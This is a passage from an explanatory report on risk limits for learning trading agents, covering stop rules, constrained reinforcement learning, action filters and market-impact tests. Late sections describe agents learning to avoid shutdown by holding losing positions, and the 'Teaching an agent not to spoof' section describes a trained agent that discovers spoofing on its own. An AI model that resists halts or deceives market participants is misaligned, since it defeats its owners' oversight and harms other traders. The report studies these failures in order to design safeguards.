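The agent stops on day four, when it has lost 20 overall. If profit had instead dropped to zero and stayed there, $S$ would have risen by 5 a day and reached 40 on the eighth day. No drawdown limit could have caught that drop, because the agent would not have lost anything. But if profit halves to 5 a day, the allowance absorbs the whole shortfall, and the alarm will go off only if bad luck reduces profit further.

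The rule also depends on the expected profit being right, and that figure usually comes from a backtest, a trial of the strategy on past prices. If an analyst tries many versions and keeps the best, its record will be partly luck. López de Prado (2015), in *Advances in Quantitative Meta-Strategies*, described an analyst who tried 100 versions of a daily strategy. The best had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary) of 2.5 a year over five years, which looks very good. After allowing for the 100 attempts and for occasional large losses, he calculated only a 90% probability that the true ratio was above zero. If a strategy's true profit was always 4 a day but its backtest showed 10, $S$ will gradually rise to the alarm level although nothing has changed. Stopping might still be sensible, but the owner would wrongly conclude that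 the strategy had got worse.

In the same slides he proposed a broader test based on the whole pattern of returns. It simulates many paths from the approved track record and checks where recent performance falls among them. In one example, returns kept the same average and variability but lost their occasional bad spells, and the test still gradually registered a change. A test like this could flag an agent that has learned a different strategy while its profits still look normal, but it can be slow. When the share of bad draws doubled from 10% to 20%, the test approached certainty only gradually over 1,000 observations, which is about four years if each is a trading day.

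### False alarms and late stops

Suppose the agent in the table still earns 10 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and each day is independent of the last. Standard approximations for the running total then give these figures:

| Alarm level | Average trading days before a false alarm | Average days to an alarm once profit drops to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 120 | about 6 |
| 40 | about 340 | about 8 |
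| 50 | about 930 | about 10 |

Raising the alarm level from 40 to 50 makes false alarms almost three times rarer but delays a real one by two days. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do in those two days. If daily profit has a standard deviation of 20 instead, an alarm level of 40 produces a false alarm after less than a month on average, so a level that suits one strategy can be useless for another.

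Investment firms face this choice with people too, when they decide how much a manager may lose before they "stop out" (dismiss) that manager. Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, worked out how long a losing spell should last if nothing is wrong. Suppose a strategy earns $\mu$ a year on average, with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the unluckiest 5% of cases, its total profit after $t$ years is below

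$\mu t - 1.645\,\sigma\sqrt{t}$

This line falls at first, because luck outweighs the average over short periods. It reaches its lowest point after $(1.645\,\sigma / 2\mu)^2$ years and returns to zero at exactly four times that many years from the start. The climb back takes three times as long as the fall, which is why the result is called "triple penance".

For a manager who averages $10 million a year with a standard deviation of $10 million, the line reaches its lowest point, a loss of $6.76 million, after eight months and returns to zero after 2.7 years. For one who averages $15 million with the same standard deviation, it reaches its lowest point, a loss of $4.51 million, after 3.6 months and returns to zero after 1.2 years. In both cases, the line takes three times as long to climb back to zero as it took to fall.

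A stop-loss set at the first figure, $6.76 million, would wrongly stop more than 5% of managers whose skill is intact, because the 5% applies to each date separately and a stop-loss is in force on every date. Under the same assumptions, with continuous monitoring, about 26% of these managers would hit the limit at some point. If the firm measured the loss from the latest peak instead of from the start, all of them would eventually hit it.

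López de Prado preferred to convert a loss into an expected recovery time. If a strategy should earn $\mu$ a year and its total profit after $t$ years is $\pi$, a negative number, the implied time under water (from the start of the loss to full recovery) is

$(\pi - \mu t)^2 / (\mu^2 t)$

For the manager who should earn $10 million a year, a loss of $2 million after six months implies about one year, and a loss of $5 million implies two. The firm can stop the strategy if the implied time is unacceptable, or if that time passes without a recovery. The second check can catch a small loss that persists but would never reach a fixed limit.

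These formulas assume that each period's result is an independent draw from the same bell curve, but in hedge fund returns, good months tend to follow good months and bad months tend to follow bad ones. Bailey and López de Prado found that ignoring this can understate the possible loss by as much as 70%, and estimated that some funds may dismiss more than three times as many skilled managers as they intend. An earlier version of the paper used monthly hedge fund indices from 1990 to 2013. According to a summary by CAIA, an association for investment professionals, it found that the recovery could take as little as 1.6 times as long as the fall, instead of three times.

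A learning agent violates the assumptions in another way, because its average profit and standard deviation are calculated from past trades, and training may since have replaced the policy that made those trades.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An agent can also stop before its profits suffer, if the market no longer resembles the one it trained on. The usual measure for a single input is how many standard deviations it is from its training average. If the spread averaged 2p in training with a standard deviation of 0.5p, a spread of 8p is 12 standard deviations away. The 1,000-share sale in the earlier order book widened the spread by that much, so an agent's own trading can create unfamiliar conditions.

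Inputs can also be normal one by one and strange together. Take two shares whose prices usually move together, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. If today's moves are $a$ and $b$ standard deviations from average, their combined distance is

$d^2 = (a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2) / (1 - \rho^2)$

If both shares rise by two standard deviations, $d^2$ is about 4. If one rises by two and the other falls by two, $d^2$ is 80, although each move alone is just as common as in the first case. A threshold of 20 would stop the agent only in the second case.

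This check fails when the training data leave out something important. Hall pointed out that Long-Term Capital Management's risk calculations did not reach back to volatile periods such as 1987, and a distance measured from a calm sample can't show how an agent will behave in a volatile market. The check also gives false alarms, since a share at a record price is outside its past range. And it misses tiny changes in inputs that flip a network's answer, because they barely change the distance. Hall wanted firms to search for such cases in stress tests.

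### What happens after the trigger

The agent can freeze (send no new orders), cancel its waiting orders, or unwind (close its positions). Freezing alone is risky because a waiting buy order can still go through afterwards. Cancelling leaves existing positions exposed. Before unwinding, the agent should normally cancel its waiting orders, or it could be selling shares while an old order buys more.

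The right speed for unwinding depends on the book. In the earlier example, selling 1,000 shares at once cost £23 compared with the best bid. Selling 500, waiting for the book to refill and then selling the other 500 would cost £4. But if the price falls by 4p during the wait, the second half loses another £20, which wipes out the saving. It makes sense to sell fast when the lender is about to seize the shares and slowly when a strategy has merely stopped earning.

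The reason for the stop also affects who should unwind the position. An agent that has reached its profit target can probably close its own position. If strange inputs triggered the stop, the owner no longer trusts the network's judgement, so a person or a simple program with a fixed selling schedule should take over.

A stop can also be partial. CXO Advisory describes a rule that halves the money in a strategy when its drawdown passes a limit, and restores the full amount once the strategy has recovered half the loss. If an account falls from 100 to 80 and the rule halves its positions, full trading resumes at 90. With only half the money invested, the strategy has to gain about 25% to reach 90, instead of 12.5%.

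An agent under a full stop could never meet that restart condition, because it has sold everything and can't earn its way back. The owner needs another test, such as letting the agent trade on paper for a month. The owner also has to decide which peak to measure drawdown from after a restart. If it's the old peak, the agent is already over its limit and stops again at once. If it's a new peak each time, three stops at 20% leave only 51% of the money. One solution is to allow a new peak but add a limit that no program can reset on the total loss.

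The rule should also specify who may restart the agent. An automatic restart suits a brief pause for a missing price feed. After a large loss or an unexplained alarm, a named person should have to find the cause before restarting the agent, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on its profit. That person should also know whether the agent kept learning during the halt, because the policy that restarts may not be the one the firm tested.

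### Why a stop-loss doesn't guarantee the exit price

The £9.70 in the fund's stop-loss is the price that triggers a sale, not a guaranteed sale price. When a trade takes place at £9.70, a simple stop-loss sends a market order, which sells at whatever prices buyers are then offering.

Suppose the share closes at £9.75 and bad news arrives overnight. In the morning the best bid is £9.30. The stop-loss triggers immediately, and even if buyers want all 5,000 shares at that price, the fund loses £3,500, or 35% of its own money, instead of the £1,500 it had planned for. If there are too few bids at £9.30, the rest of the shares sell for less, and other holders' stop-losses may be using up the same bids.

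The fund could instead set a minimum sale price of, say, £9.60. It wouldn't sell at £9.30, but it would still own all 5,000 shares and could lose more if the price kept falling. An ordinary order can't guarantee both a minimum price and a sale.

Rules that force a sale can leave most of a loss in place. *FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026), a preprint without peer review, tested an agent on historical data from the NASDAQ market. It combined forced selling with a penalty for dangerous positions and a filter for unreliable warnings from a language model. The maximum drawdown fell from 58.37% to 56.09%. All three parts changed together, so it is unclear from the result what the forced selling achieved on its own, or whether it came too late or at poor prices.

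To fix the price in advance, the fund would have to pay someone else to take the risk. It could buy a put option, a contract that gives it the right to sell its shares at £9.70 until a set date. The seller charges for this whether or not the price falls, and must be able to pay if it does.

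## How are constraints built into what the agent learns?

A stopping rule has no effect until its condition holds. A designer can also build limits into training, so that the agent learns to trade within them from the start. In the earlier volume example, the agent earns $10q - q^2$ by buying $q$ units of an underpriced asset, so without a limit it buys 5. Suppose the designer wants it to buy no more than 2.5.

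### Charging for unwanted behaviour

The simplest method is a penalty in the reward:

$r' = r - wc$

The agent's reward is $r - wc$, where $r$ is the profit, $c$ is the amount of unwanted behaviour and $w$ is the penalty per unit of that behaviour. Suppose the profit from buying $q$ units is $10q - q^2$. If $c$ is the number of units bought and $w$ is 5, the reward becomes $10q - q^2 - 5q$, which is highest at 2.5 units.

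The right charge depends on the market. If the asset is later worth 20 more than its price instead of 10, an agent still charged 5 a unit does best to buy 7.5 units. The penalty sets the charge per unit but not how many units the agent buys, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit during training or afterwards.

Designers often combine several goals in the reward. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025) add the annual return to two measures of performance relative to the market, then subtract a penalty for downside risk. Downside risk is the square root of the average squared daily loss, with days without a loss counted as zero. The weight on each term determines what the agent prefers. Suppose one policy returns 12% with a downside risk of 8%, and another returns 8% with a downside risk of 2%. Counting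 only these two terms, the first policy scores 8 and the second 7 if return has a weight of 1 and risk a weight of 0.5. If both weights are 1, the first scores 4 and the second 6. Srivastava and colleagues choose the weights by training agents with many combinations and comparing them on historical data.

The exact form of a penalty also matters. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, use this reward in one of their simulated markets:

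$R_t = [\text{DSR}_t - \eta\,(\Delta DD_t)^2] \times s$

$\text{DSR}_t$ rewards trades that improve the Sharpe ratio, $\Delta DD_t$ is the day's increase in drawdown (zero if there was none), $\eta$ is the weight on the penalty and $s$ is a scaling factor. Because the increase is squared, a drawdown that grows by 10 percentage points in one day incurs ten times the total penalty of one that grows by a point a day for ten days, although both leave the owner equally far below the peak.

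They also used an automatic search to choose the penalty weight $\eta$, along with many other settings, to get the best Sharpe ratio. Some of the resulting agents had a better Sharpe ratio but larger drawdowns. A designer who wants the penalty to protect someone should probably not tune its weight for performance.

### A charge that rises until the limit holds

Instead of guessing the charge, the designer can state the limit and let training find the charge. This is a constrained Markov decision process:

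maximise $E[\sum r_t]$ subject to $E[\sum c_t] \le d$

Here $r_t$ is the profit at each step, $c_t$ is the cost that the designer wants to limit, $d$ is the limit and $E$ is an average over everything that could happen. The usual method trains the agent to maximise

$E[\sum r_t] - \lambda\,(E[\sum c_t] - d)$

and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each round:

$\lambda_{new} = \max(0,\ \lambda_{old} + k\,(\text{measured cost} - d))$

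The multiplier rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. With a step size $k$ of 1 and a limit of 2.5 units, the volume example goes like this:

| Round | Multiplier | Units bought | Units over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 3.13 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 4.38 | 2.81 | 0.31 |
| Eventually | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The final multiplier is the shadow price, the profit gained by loosening the limit by one unit. If $P(d)$ is the highest profit available under the limit $d$, then

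$\lambda^* = P'(d) = 10 - 2d$

For example, raising the limit from 2.5 to 2.6 increases the profit from 18.75 to 19.24, a gain of about 5 per unit. If the external cost is $q^2$, the harm also grows by 5 per unit at a limit of 2.5, so the limit is right. At a limit of 1, the shadow price would be 8 but the harm would grow by only 2 per unit, so the limit would be too tight.

The agent breaks the limit in every early round, which is fine in a simulator but not with real money. If training succeeds, the final policy meets the limit on average, but only in a market like the one it trained on. Once the designer freezes the policy, nothing raises the penalty for breaking the limit when conditions change.

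Enkhsaikhan and Jo (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian Risk-constrained Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, applied a version of this to an agent that divides money among several assets. They limited its value at risk, the loss it should exceed only on a small share of occasions, such as one day in twenty. One neural network chooses the portfolio, a second estimates future profit and a third estimates value at risk. Training adjusts the first network to minimise

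$-Q + \lambda C + \frac{\rho}{2}C^2$

Here $Q$ is the estimated profit and $C$ is the amount by which the estimated risk exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. The squared term makes large breaches expensive before $\lambda$ has had time to rise. They compared the result with four other agents:

| Training method | Annual return | Breaches of the limit | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise return, no constraint | 40.3% | 154 | 0.28 |
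| Multiplier and squared term | 35.7% | 0 | 0.34 |
| Risk-averse Bayesian method | 33.0% | 28 | 0.34 |
| Maximise Sharpe ratio (TRPO) | 26.8% | 93 | 0.39 |
| Maximise Sharpe ratio (PPO) | 26.6% | 187 | 0.22 |

The agent in the top row used the same underlying algorithm as the constrained one, so the differences in their results can be attributed to the constraint, which removed every breach and lowered the annual return by 4.6 percentage points. Both agents trained on the Sharpe ratio often broke the limit, so rewarding return per unit of risk cannot replace a limit on risk.

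The result is hard to generalise because Enkhsaikhan and Jo do not name the market or the dates. The limit also applies to a risk estimate based on past returns, so an agent with no breaches could still have lost more than the limit. Because $C$ is never negative, their multiplier can rise but never fall, which could leave the agent more cautious than the limit requires.

### Why a limit on an average can mislead

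Suppose an owner allows an average loss of 10% in a crash. A policy that loses 10% in every crash meets this limit. So does a policy that loses nothing in nine crashes out of ten and everything in the tenth:

| Measure of loss | Loses 10% every time | Loses everything one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 10% |
| Value at risk (exceeded at most one time in ten) | 10% | 0% |
| Average of the worst tenth of cases | 10% | 100% |

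Value at risk makes the dangerous policy look safer, because it ignores how far a loss exceeds the threshold.

A market stability limit can fail in the same way. Suppose the asset in the volume example is underpriced by 10 half the time and by 20 the other half, and the limit allows the agent to buy 2.5 units on average. The multiplier settles at 10, and the agent buys nothing in the first case and 5 units in the second. It meets the limit exactly, but if the external cost is $q^2$, the average external cost is 12.5, twice what it would be if the agent bought 2.5 units every time.

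The bottom row of the table is the conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases. If $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is 0.9, so that the worst tenth counts, the formula is

$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\nu \left\{ \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E[\max(0,\ L - \nu)] \right\}$

The formula adds each possible threshold $\nu$ to a scaled average of the losses in excess of it, and takes the lowest total. For the dangerous policy, a threshold of zero gives $0 + 10 \times (0.1 \times 100\%)$, or 100%. In training, the designer simulates many runs, uses the formula's result as the cost in the constrained problem, and adjusts the policy, threshold and multiplier together.

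As with other limits trained with a multiplier, the agent can breach this one during training, and afterwards the limit holds only in conditions like those in the training data. It also averages over the bad cases, so a 20% limit on the average loss in the worst tenth of cases allows a policy that loses everything one time in fifty and nothing the rest of the time.

Bad cases are also rare in the data. Ten years of prices contain about 2,500 trading days, so the worst 1% is 25 days, and many of those may come from the same crisis. An agent can learn to survive that crisis without learning much about the next one.

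Benhenda (2025), in *FinRL-DeepSeek*, built a risk-sensitive trading agent that uses financial news, and tested it on past Nasdaq-100 prices. According to FinRL Contest's *Task 1 FinRL-DeepSeek for Stock Trading*, the system combines a tail-loss limit with a language model that scores the news for risk and tone. The risk score adds a penalty to risky actions, and the tone score makes the agent's trades larger or smaller.

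Such signals don't necessarily change what an agent does. In *FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents*, a standard agent ignored the warnings in the news and followed price momentum. The preprint's penalty and forced selling were meant to correct this, but the maximum drawdown only fell from 58.37% to 56.09%. An account needs a 140% gain to recover from the larger drawdown and a 128% gain to recover from the smaller one. The constraints also increased returns in this test, but they provided very little protection.

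### Blocking or correcting each action

A filter is a separate program between the agent and the market. It replaces each proposed action $a$ with the closest permitted one:

$a' = \arg\min_{b\,\in\,\text{permitted}} \|b - a\|$

If the agent proposes buying 5 units and the limit is 2.5, the filter reduces the order to 2.5. A cruder filter would block the order. Abbade and Costa use simple filters of the first kind, which cap the agent's holding in each share and reduce any trade that exceeds a set fraction of the day's volume.

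Unlike a penalty or a multiplier, a filter can enforce a hard constraint on every action, during training and afterwards. But the constraint must be on something that can be calculated before the trade, such as the size of an order or the leverage at current prices. A filter can't guarantee a maximum loss, because the loss depends on the next price, which isn't known yet.

A filter can also hide what the agent has learned. If the filter cuts proposals to buy 3, 5 or 8 units to 2.5, they all earn the same reward, and the agent has no reason to propose 2.5 itself. If the filter then fails, the agent may buy 8. The designer can reduce this problem by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward for each correction. Adding a filter only after training creates a different risk. If the agent has learned to buy 1,000 shares in one company while selling 1,000 in a similar one as protection, a filter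 that halves only the sale leaves it with a position it never learned to manage.

A filter that waits until the agent reaches its limit may act too late. A barrier function slows the agent down as it approaches. Let $h$ be the gap between the limit and the current risk. The filter permits an action only if

$h_{t+1} - h_t + K(h_t) \ge 0$

The function $K$ sets how quickly the gap between the current risk and the risk limit may shrink. For example, if $K(h)$ is $h/2$, the gap can at most halve at each step. With a risk limit of 20% and a current risk of 12%, the agent's risk can rise to 16%, then 18%, then 19%, without ever passing 20%.

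Li, Huang and Tam (2023) believed their paper, *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Barrier Functions for Adaptive Risk Management*, was the first to combine barrier functions with reinforcement learning in finance. Their filter estimated a portfolio's risk from how its assets had recently moved together, and adjusted the agent's choice when that risk got too close to the limit. The filter became looser in rising markets, to earn more, and stricter in falling ones. They noted that it did not give absolute control over risk. A sudden crash after a long, calm rise would probably come when the filter was at its loosest and its risk estimate was too low.

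A filter can also have too many rules to satisfy. *Investor Preference-Aware Portfolio Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Tam and Yeung, tested a filter with seven rules, including limits on risk, trading volume and the total weight of any one industry. The agent proposed a portfolio of ten large companies, and a search program looked for the smallest change that would satisfy every rule. Over 814 test days, the system met all seven rules on 71% of days with companies from the S&P 500 index and on 94% with companies from the Dow Jones index. The best alternative met all seven on 11% and 14% of days, respectively.

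On the S&P 500 companies, the system also had the highest annual return of the twelve methods, at 25.3%. On the Dow Jones companies it returned 14.0%, while the best alternative returned 16.3% but almost never met all the rules. The system follows the rules better than the alternatives, but a filter that fails on 29% of days doesn't enforce a hard constraint. The search may miss a set of trades that meets every rule, or there may not be one. For example, if an industry makes up 60% of a portfolio and the limit is 30%, the agent has to sell half of those shares, but the limit on trading volume may forbid that. The designer needs to decide in advance which rule to relax when they conflict.

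### Removing the forbidden actions

Another approach is to give the agent only actions that satisfy the constraint. Petre-Luca (2026) tested this on pairs of similar companies in *Enhancing Financial Algorithms for Pairs Trading using Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology. When the gap between two share prices is unusually wide, a pairs trader buys the cheap share and sells the expensive one short, expecting the gap to close. The combined position is market-neutral, meaning a general rise or fall in share prices should have little effect on it.

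Petre-Luca's constrained agent chooses a single number, $a$, between −1 and 1. A program converts it into the two positions:

$w = \frac{a}{1+\beta}\,[1,\ -\beta]$

Here $\beta$ is the hedge ratio, which sets how much of the second share offsets the first. The agent can choose the direction and the size of the trade but can't buy both shares. A free agent chose the two positions independently. Both trained on simulated prices modelled on 2016–2019, then traded on real prices from 2020–2023. These are the annual returns after trading costs of 0.1%:

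| Strategy | Visa and Mastercard | McDonald's and Yum |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained agent | 3% | 2% |
| Free agent | 10% | 6% |
| Fixed rule for pairs trading | 5% | 7% |
| Buy and hold both shares | 11% | 11% |
| Risk-free investment | 5% | 5% |

The constrained agent earned less than a risk-free investment. It usually got the direction of the trade right, but it kept more than 80% of its money in the market on average and didn't learn when to stay out, even though it could have stayed out by choosing zero. The fixed rule traded only when the gap was wide, and the free agent learned to hold mostly cash.

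Without trading costs, the free agent often bought both shares and gained from the rising market, which the constraint is meant to prevent. The constraint made results more consistent between training runs, but the agent couldn't learn from it when to trade. The evidence is thin because the main comparison covers only two pairs, with four training runs for each. The hedge ratio also stayed at its 2016–2019 value, although Petre-Luca found that the true ratio drifts over time. If the true ratio drifts far enough, the agent can obey its constraint and still be exposed to the market.

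### Tests in which the agent cannot move prices

The Delft agents, the portfolio agents with filters and the news-reading agents all traded on recorded prices in their tests. In this kind of historical replay, the next day's price is the same whether the agent buys ten shares or ten million. Enkhsaikhan and Jo deducted a 0.25% fee from each trade but didn't include price impact either. These tests can measure protection for the owner, at least if the owner trades in small amounts, but not protection for the market.

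In the volume example, replay removes the $q^2$ from $10q - q^2$, so every extra unit earns 10 and the agent learns to buy as much as it can. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, try to correct this without building a full simulator. Their agent trains on historical data but evaluates each policy by its value in the worst of several possible markets:

$V^\pi = \min_{u\,\in\,U} V_u^\pi$

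Each $u$ is one way the agent's trades could change what happens next. Suppose the true profit is $10q - kq^2$ and the designer knows only that $k$ lies between 0.75 and 1.25. The agent plans for the worst case, $k = 1.25$, and buys 4 units. If $k$ turns out to be 1, it earns 24 instead of the maximum of 25, so guarding against the worst case reduces its profit only slightly.

Older versions of this method also prepare for implausible cases, such as a price that falls because the agent bought. Ma and Huang focus on price moves in the direction that a trade would normally cause. In tests on historical data with simulated price impact, their agent had a better Sharpe ratio than the existing methods they tried, and it coped better as trades became larger. They acknowledge that the agent can still be too cautious. It considers price impact only where that impact lowers its own profit, so the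 method leaves out external costs.

Abbade and Costa tested how much a realistic trading cost changes behaviour. They trained five algorithms on daily prices of companies in the NASDAQ 100 index and kept 2025 for the final test. In one version each trade cost a flat 0.1%. In the other, the cost included a term that grew with the square of the trade:

$\text{cost} = \beta\,\sigma\,\frac{x^2}{V}\,P$

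Here $x$ is the number of shares traded, $V$ is the usual daily volume, $\sigma$ is the daily volatility, $P$ is the price and $\beta$ is a constant. Doubling a trade quadruples this part of the cost.

One untuned agent traded 19% of its portfolio a day under the flat cost and 1% under the realistic one. Its return fell only from 22% to 18%, and its Sharpe ratio rose slightly. A realistic cost can therefore restrain an agent that has no explicit limit on trading. But the effect depended on the algorithm. One tuned agent's return fell from 34% under the flat cost to 25% under the realistic one, while another's rose from 24% to 30%. Some agents also traded more and more as training continued, under either cost. The tests still used recorded prices with a formula added, so no other trader reacted to the agent.

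*Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath, 2026) includes such reactions. Its agent must quote prices for an option and follow hedging rules set by a regulator or its employer. If the agent has sold options that gain £500 in value for every £1 rise in a share, it can hedge by holding 500 shares. If the share price rises and the options become more sensitive to it, the agent may need another 100 shares, and buying them pushes the price up further. In the model, its purchases also make other people's purchases more likely for a while.

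The model restricts each order to the volume available in the order book. Aubert and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent can't make a planned trade cheaper by first trading the other way to move the price. This is useful because an agent trained in the model won't learn to manipulate prices just because it works there. The proof doesn't cover real markets, because the model assumes that the order book keeps the same shape over time, while bids in a real market can disappear just when the agent needs to trade.

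### Teaching an agent not to spoof

Many rules about conduct, unlike limits on volume or loss, are not stated as numbers. Under US law, for example, a trader spoofs by placing an order while already planning to cancel it before it trades. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) used reinforcement learning to model why traders spoof. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tried to train an agent not to.

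Byrd simulated a market of about 1,000 simple traders and ten fast ones that predict short-term price moves from the order book. He then added a spoofer he had programmed himself. It buys shares and places more bids just below the best one. The fast traders treat these bids as real demand and push the price up. The spoofer then sells its shares and cancels the bids. It made money at the expense of the fast traders. The simple traders did slightly better than they had without the spoofer, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them.

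Byrd next trained a neural network to recognise spoofing. He recorded every agent's orders and cancellations and divided them into blocks of twenty to use as training data. Of about 2.6 million blocks, 3.2% contained spoofing. The network gives each block a score, $\Theta$, between 0 (normal) and 1 (spoofing). The sequence of actions matters because selling and then cancelling a set of bids looks suspicious, while the same actions in a different sequence may be innocent.

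Byrd then replaced his spoofer with a learning agent whose reward was trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. It discovered spoofing without any instruction to deceive. To discourage this, he reduced the reward for profitable sales:

$r' = r \times (1 - \Theta)$

A gain of £100 with a score of 0.9 counts as £10. The formula doesn't shrink losses, because that would make spoofing more attractive.

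Byrd also changed how the agent picks its actions. For each possible action, the network scores the block that would result, and the agent chooses with probability

$P(a) \propto e^{Q_a (1 - \Theta_a)}$

where $Q_a$ is the estimated value of action $a$. Suppose a spoofing action has a value of 2 and a score of 0.9, while an honest one has a value of 1 and a score of 0.1. Without the adjustment the agent would spoof 73% of the time, and with it 33%. So this works like a penalty and not like a filter, because the forbidden action remains possible. The formula also backfires if the values are negative. With values of −2 and −1 and the same scores, the adjustment raises the chance of spoofing from 27% to 67%. A designer who copies it would have to keep the values positive.

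The trained agent avoided spoofing and stayed profitable, but it earned less than it could have by spoofing. This is encouraging because Byrd didn't have to define spoofing himself; the network learned to recognise it from examples. But those examples came from a single hand-written strategy in a simulated market, and he could label them because he knew which agent was the spoofer. Public market data is anonymous, so a firm outside the simulator couldn't easily find enough labelled examples. The network might also fail to detect a strategy that spreads its deception over more than twenty actions.

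### Training on the rule book

Hall's proposal covered more than a single offence. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024), it would require firms to train deep trading algorithms to behave consistently with the regulatory rule book. Finextra's *AI should be trained to respect a regulatory constitution* reports that another Bank of England policymaker, who cited Hall's speech, also favoured training AI to respect a regulatory "constitution".

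Different rules would need different methods. A filter can enforce a maximum position because it can count shares, but a rule against spoofing needs something like Byrd's network. For an agent built on a language model, a firm could have people or another model check proposed trades against the written rules, then train the agent towards the trades they approve. The agent would then learn these reviewers' interpretation of the rules, including their mistakes. Byrd points out that many rules require interpretation and that penalties come years later, so real enforcement can't easily supply the training signal.

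Rules about intent are especially hard to turn into a penalty. Suppose two agents each bid for 500 shares at £9.99 and cancel three seconds later. One cancels because the price of a related share has fallen, and the other because its bid has already misled another trader. A penalty on cancellations would treat both the same and discourage the honest agent from bidding.

It isn't clear that a learning agent can have the intent that the law describes. The US regulator's guidance excludes reckless trading from spoofing, and Byrd suggests that an agent that learns to spoof by accident may therefore not break the law. A firm could train its agent to follow the letter of this rule and still end up with one that misleads other traders.

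Instead of judging intent, a designer could use a simulator to test whether a bid would still be worth placing if nobody else could see it. A spoofing bid earns money only by changing what others do, so hiding it removes its value, whereas an honest bid still earns money when someone sells to the agent. The difference between a bid's value when visible and when hidden could serve as the cost $c$ in any of the formulas above. This would work only if the simulated traders reacted as real ones do, and it would also penalise honest bids that happen to influence others. Hall warned that whatever a reward function measures becomes the target, even if it is only a stand-in for what people want. An agent trained on this cost might learn to pass the test in the simulator without trading honestly in the real market.

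## Will a trained agent keep to a limit that costs it profit?

A stop in the training simulator changes which trades earn reward, so it also changes what the agent learns. Take a gamble that wins 6 or loses 10 with equal chances. It is worth −2 on average, so an agent should refuse it. But suppose the account is 2 away from its stop-loss, and the simulator assumes that every exit happens exactly at the stop. A loss then costs 2 instead of 10, and the simulator values the gamble at

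$\frac{1}{2} \times 6 - \frac{1}{2} \times 2 = +2$

If the account is $d$ away from the stop, the gamble's simulated value is $(6 - d)/2$ for any $d$ up to 10. The agent therefore learns to refuse the gamble when the account is more than 6 from the stop and to accept it when the account is closer, which is when the owner has the least room for another loss.

In a real market, the stop would work some of the time. If a fraction $p$ of the losses jump past the stop and cost the full 10, the true value with 2 left is

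$\frac{1}{2} \times 6 - \frac{1}{2}\,[2(1-p) + 10p] = 2 - 4p$

So the gamble is worth taking if fewer than half of the losses jump past the stop. The designer needs a realistic figure for $p$, which is hard to estimate because large jumps are rare in historical data.

Some simulators in use make this kind of mistake. DX Research Group runs platforms on which customers set up trading agents built on language models. On its newer platform, most agents trade pretend money at live prices. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) discloses that the simulator fills every order at the current price and closes over-borrowed positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would. An agent trained on those results could learn that heavily borrowed positions survive price falls that would wipe them out on the real exchange. The group has begun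 training a model on records of its agents' decisions.

The same distortion can arise even with realistic prices if someone else bears part of the loss. The leveraged fund from earlier has £10,000 of its own money. If it loses £12,000 and owes nothing beyond its assets, the lender bears the last £2,000. An agent rewarded only for changes in the fund's own money would receive no penalty for that £2,000.

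### Why an agent may learn to avoid a halt

An agent that earns reward at every step loses all later reward when it is halted. Suppose an agent expects to make 10 a day for the next 20 days, and a rule halts it permanently once its losses on closed positions pass 100. The agent holds a position that is down 110 and will probably lose another 30. If it sells now, it loses 110 and gives up 200 of future profit. If it holds the position until the last day, it loses 140 on average but keeps the 200. Training for profit therefore teaches the agent to keep the losing position open.

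The designer can fix this rule by counting losses on open positions too. But the agent still has 200 at stake, so it may learn another way to avoid the halt. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for reinforcement learning, describes the general problem. If shutdown brings a return of zero, an agent that expects positive reward can gain by preventing it, and an agent that expects negative reward can gain by causing it. For example, an agent that expects to lose 5 a day for 20 days gains 100 by triggering its own halt.

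Switching off learning during the halt may not help. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that if the halt also ends the training run, the agent still collects less reward from that run.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to interrupt a learning agent without biasing what it learns. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designer considers the outdoor job more important.

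"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, rather than as part of the task. When someone presses a stop button, the agent switches with probability $\theta$ to a separate interruption policy, such as selling everything, and otherwise continues with its ordinary policy. A learning method is safely interruptible if the ordinary policy still converges to the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent again.

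Q-learning, the method in Dou and colleagues' collusion experiments, has this property. It updates its table using the best action available in the next situation, even if the agent then does something else. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next, so it moves each entry towards

$r + \rho\, Q(s', a')$

where $r$ is the reward just earned, $\rho$ is the weight on the future and $s'$ is the next situation.

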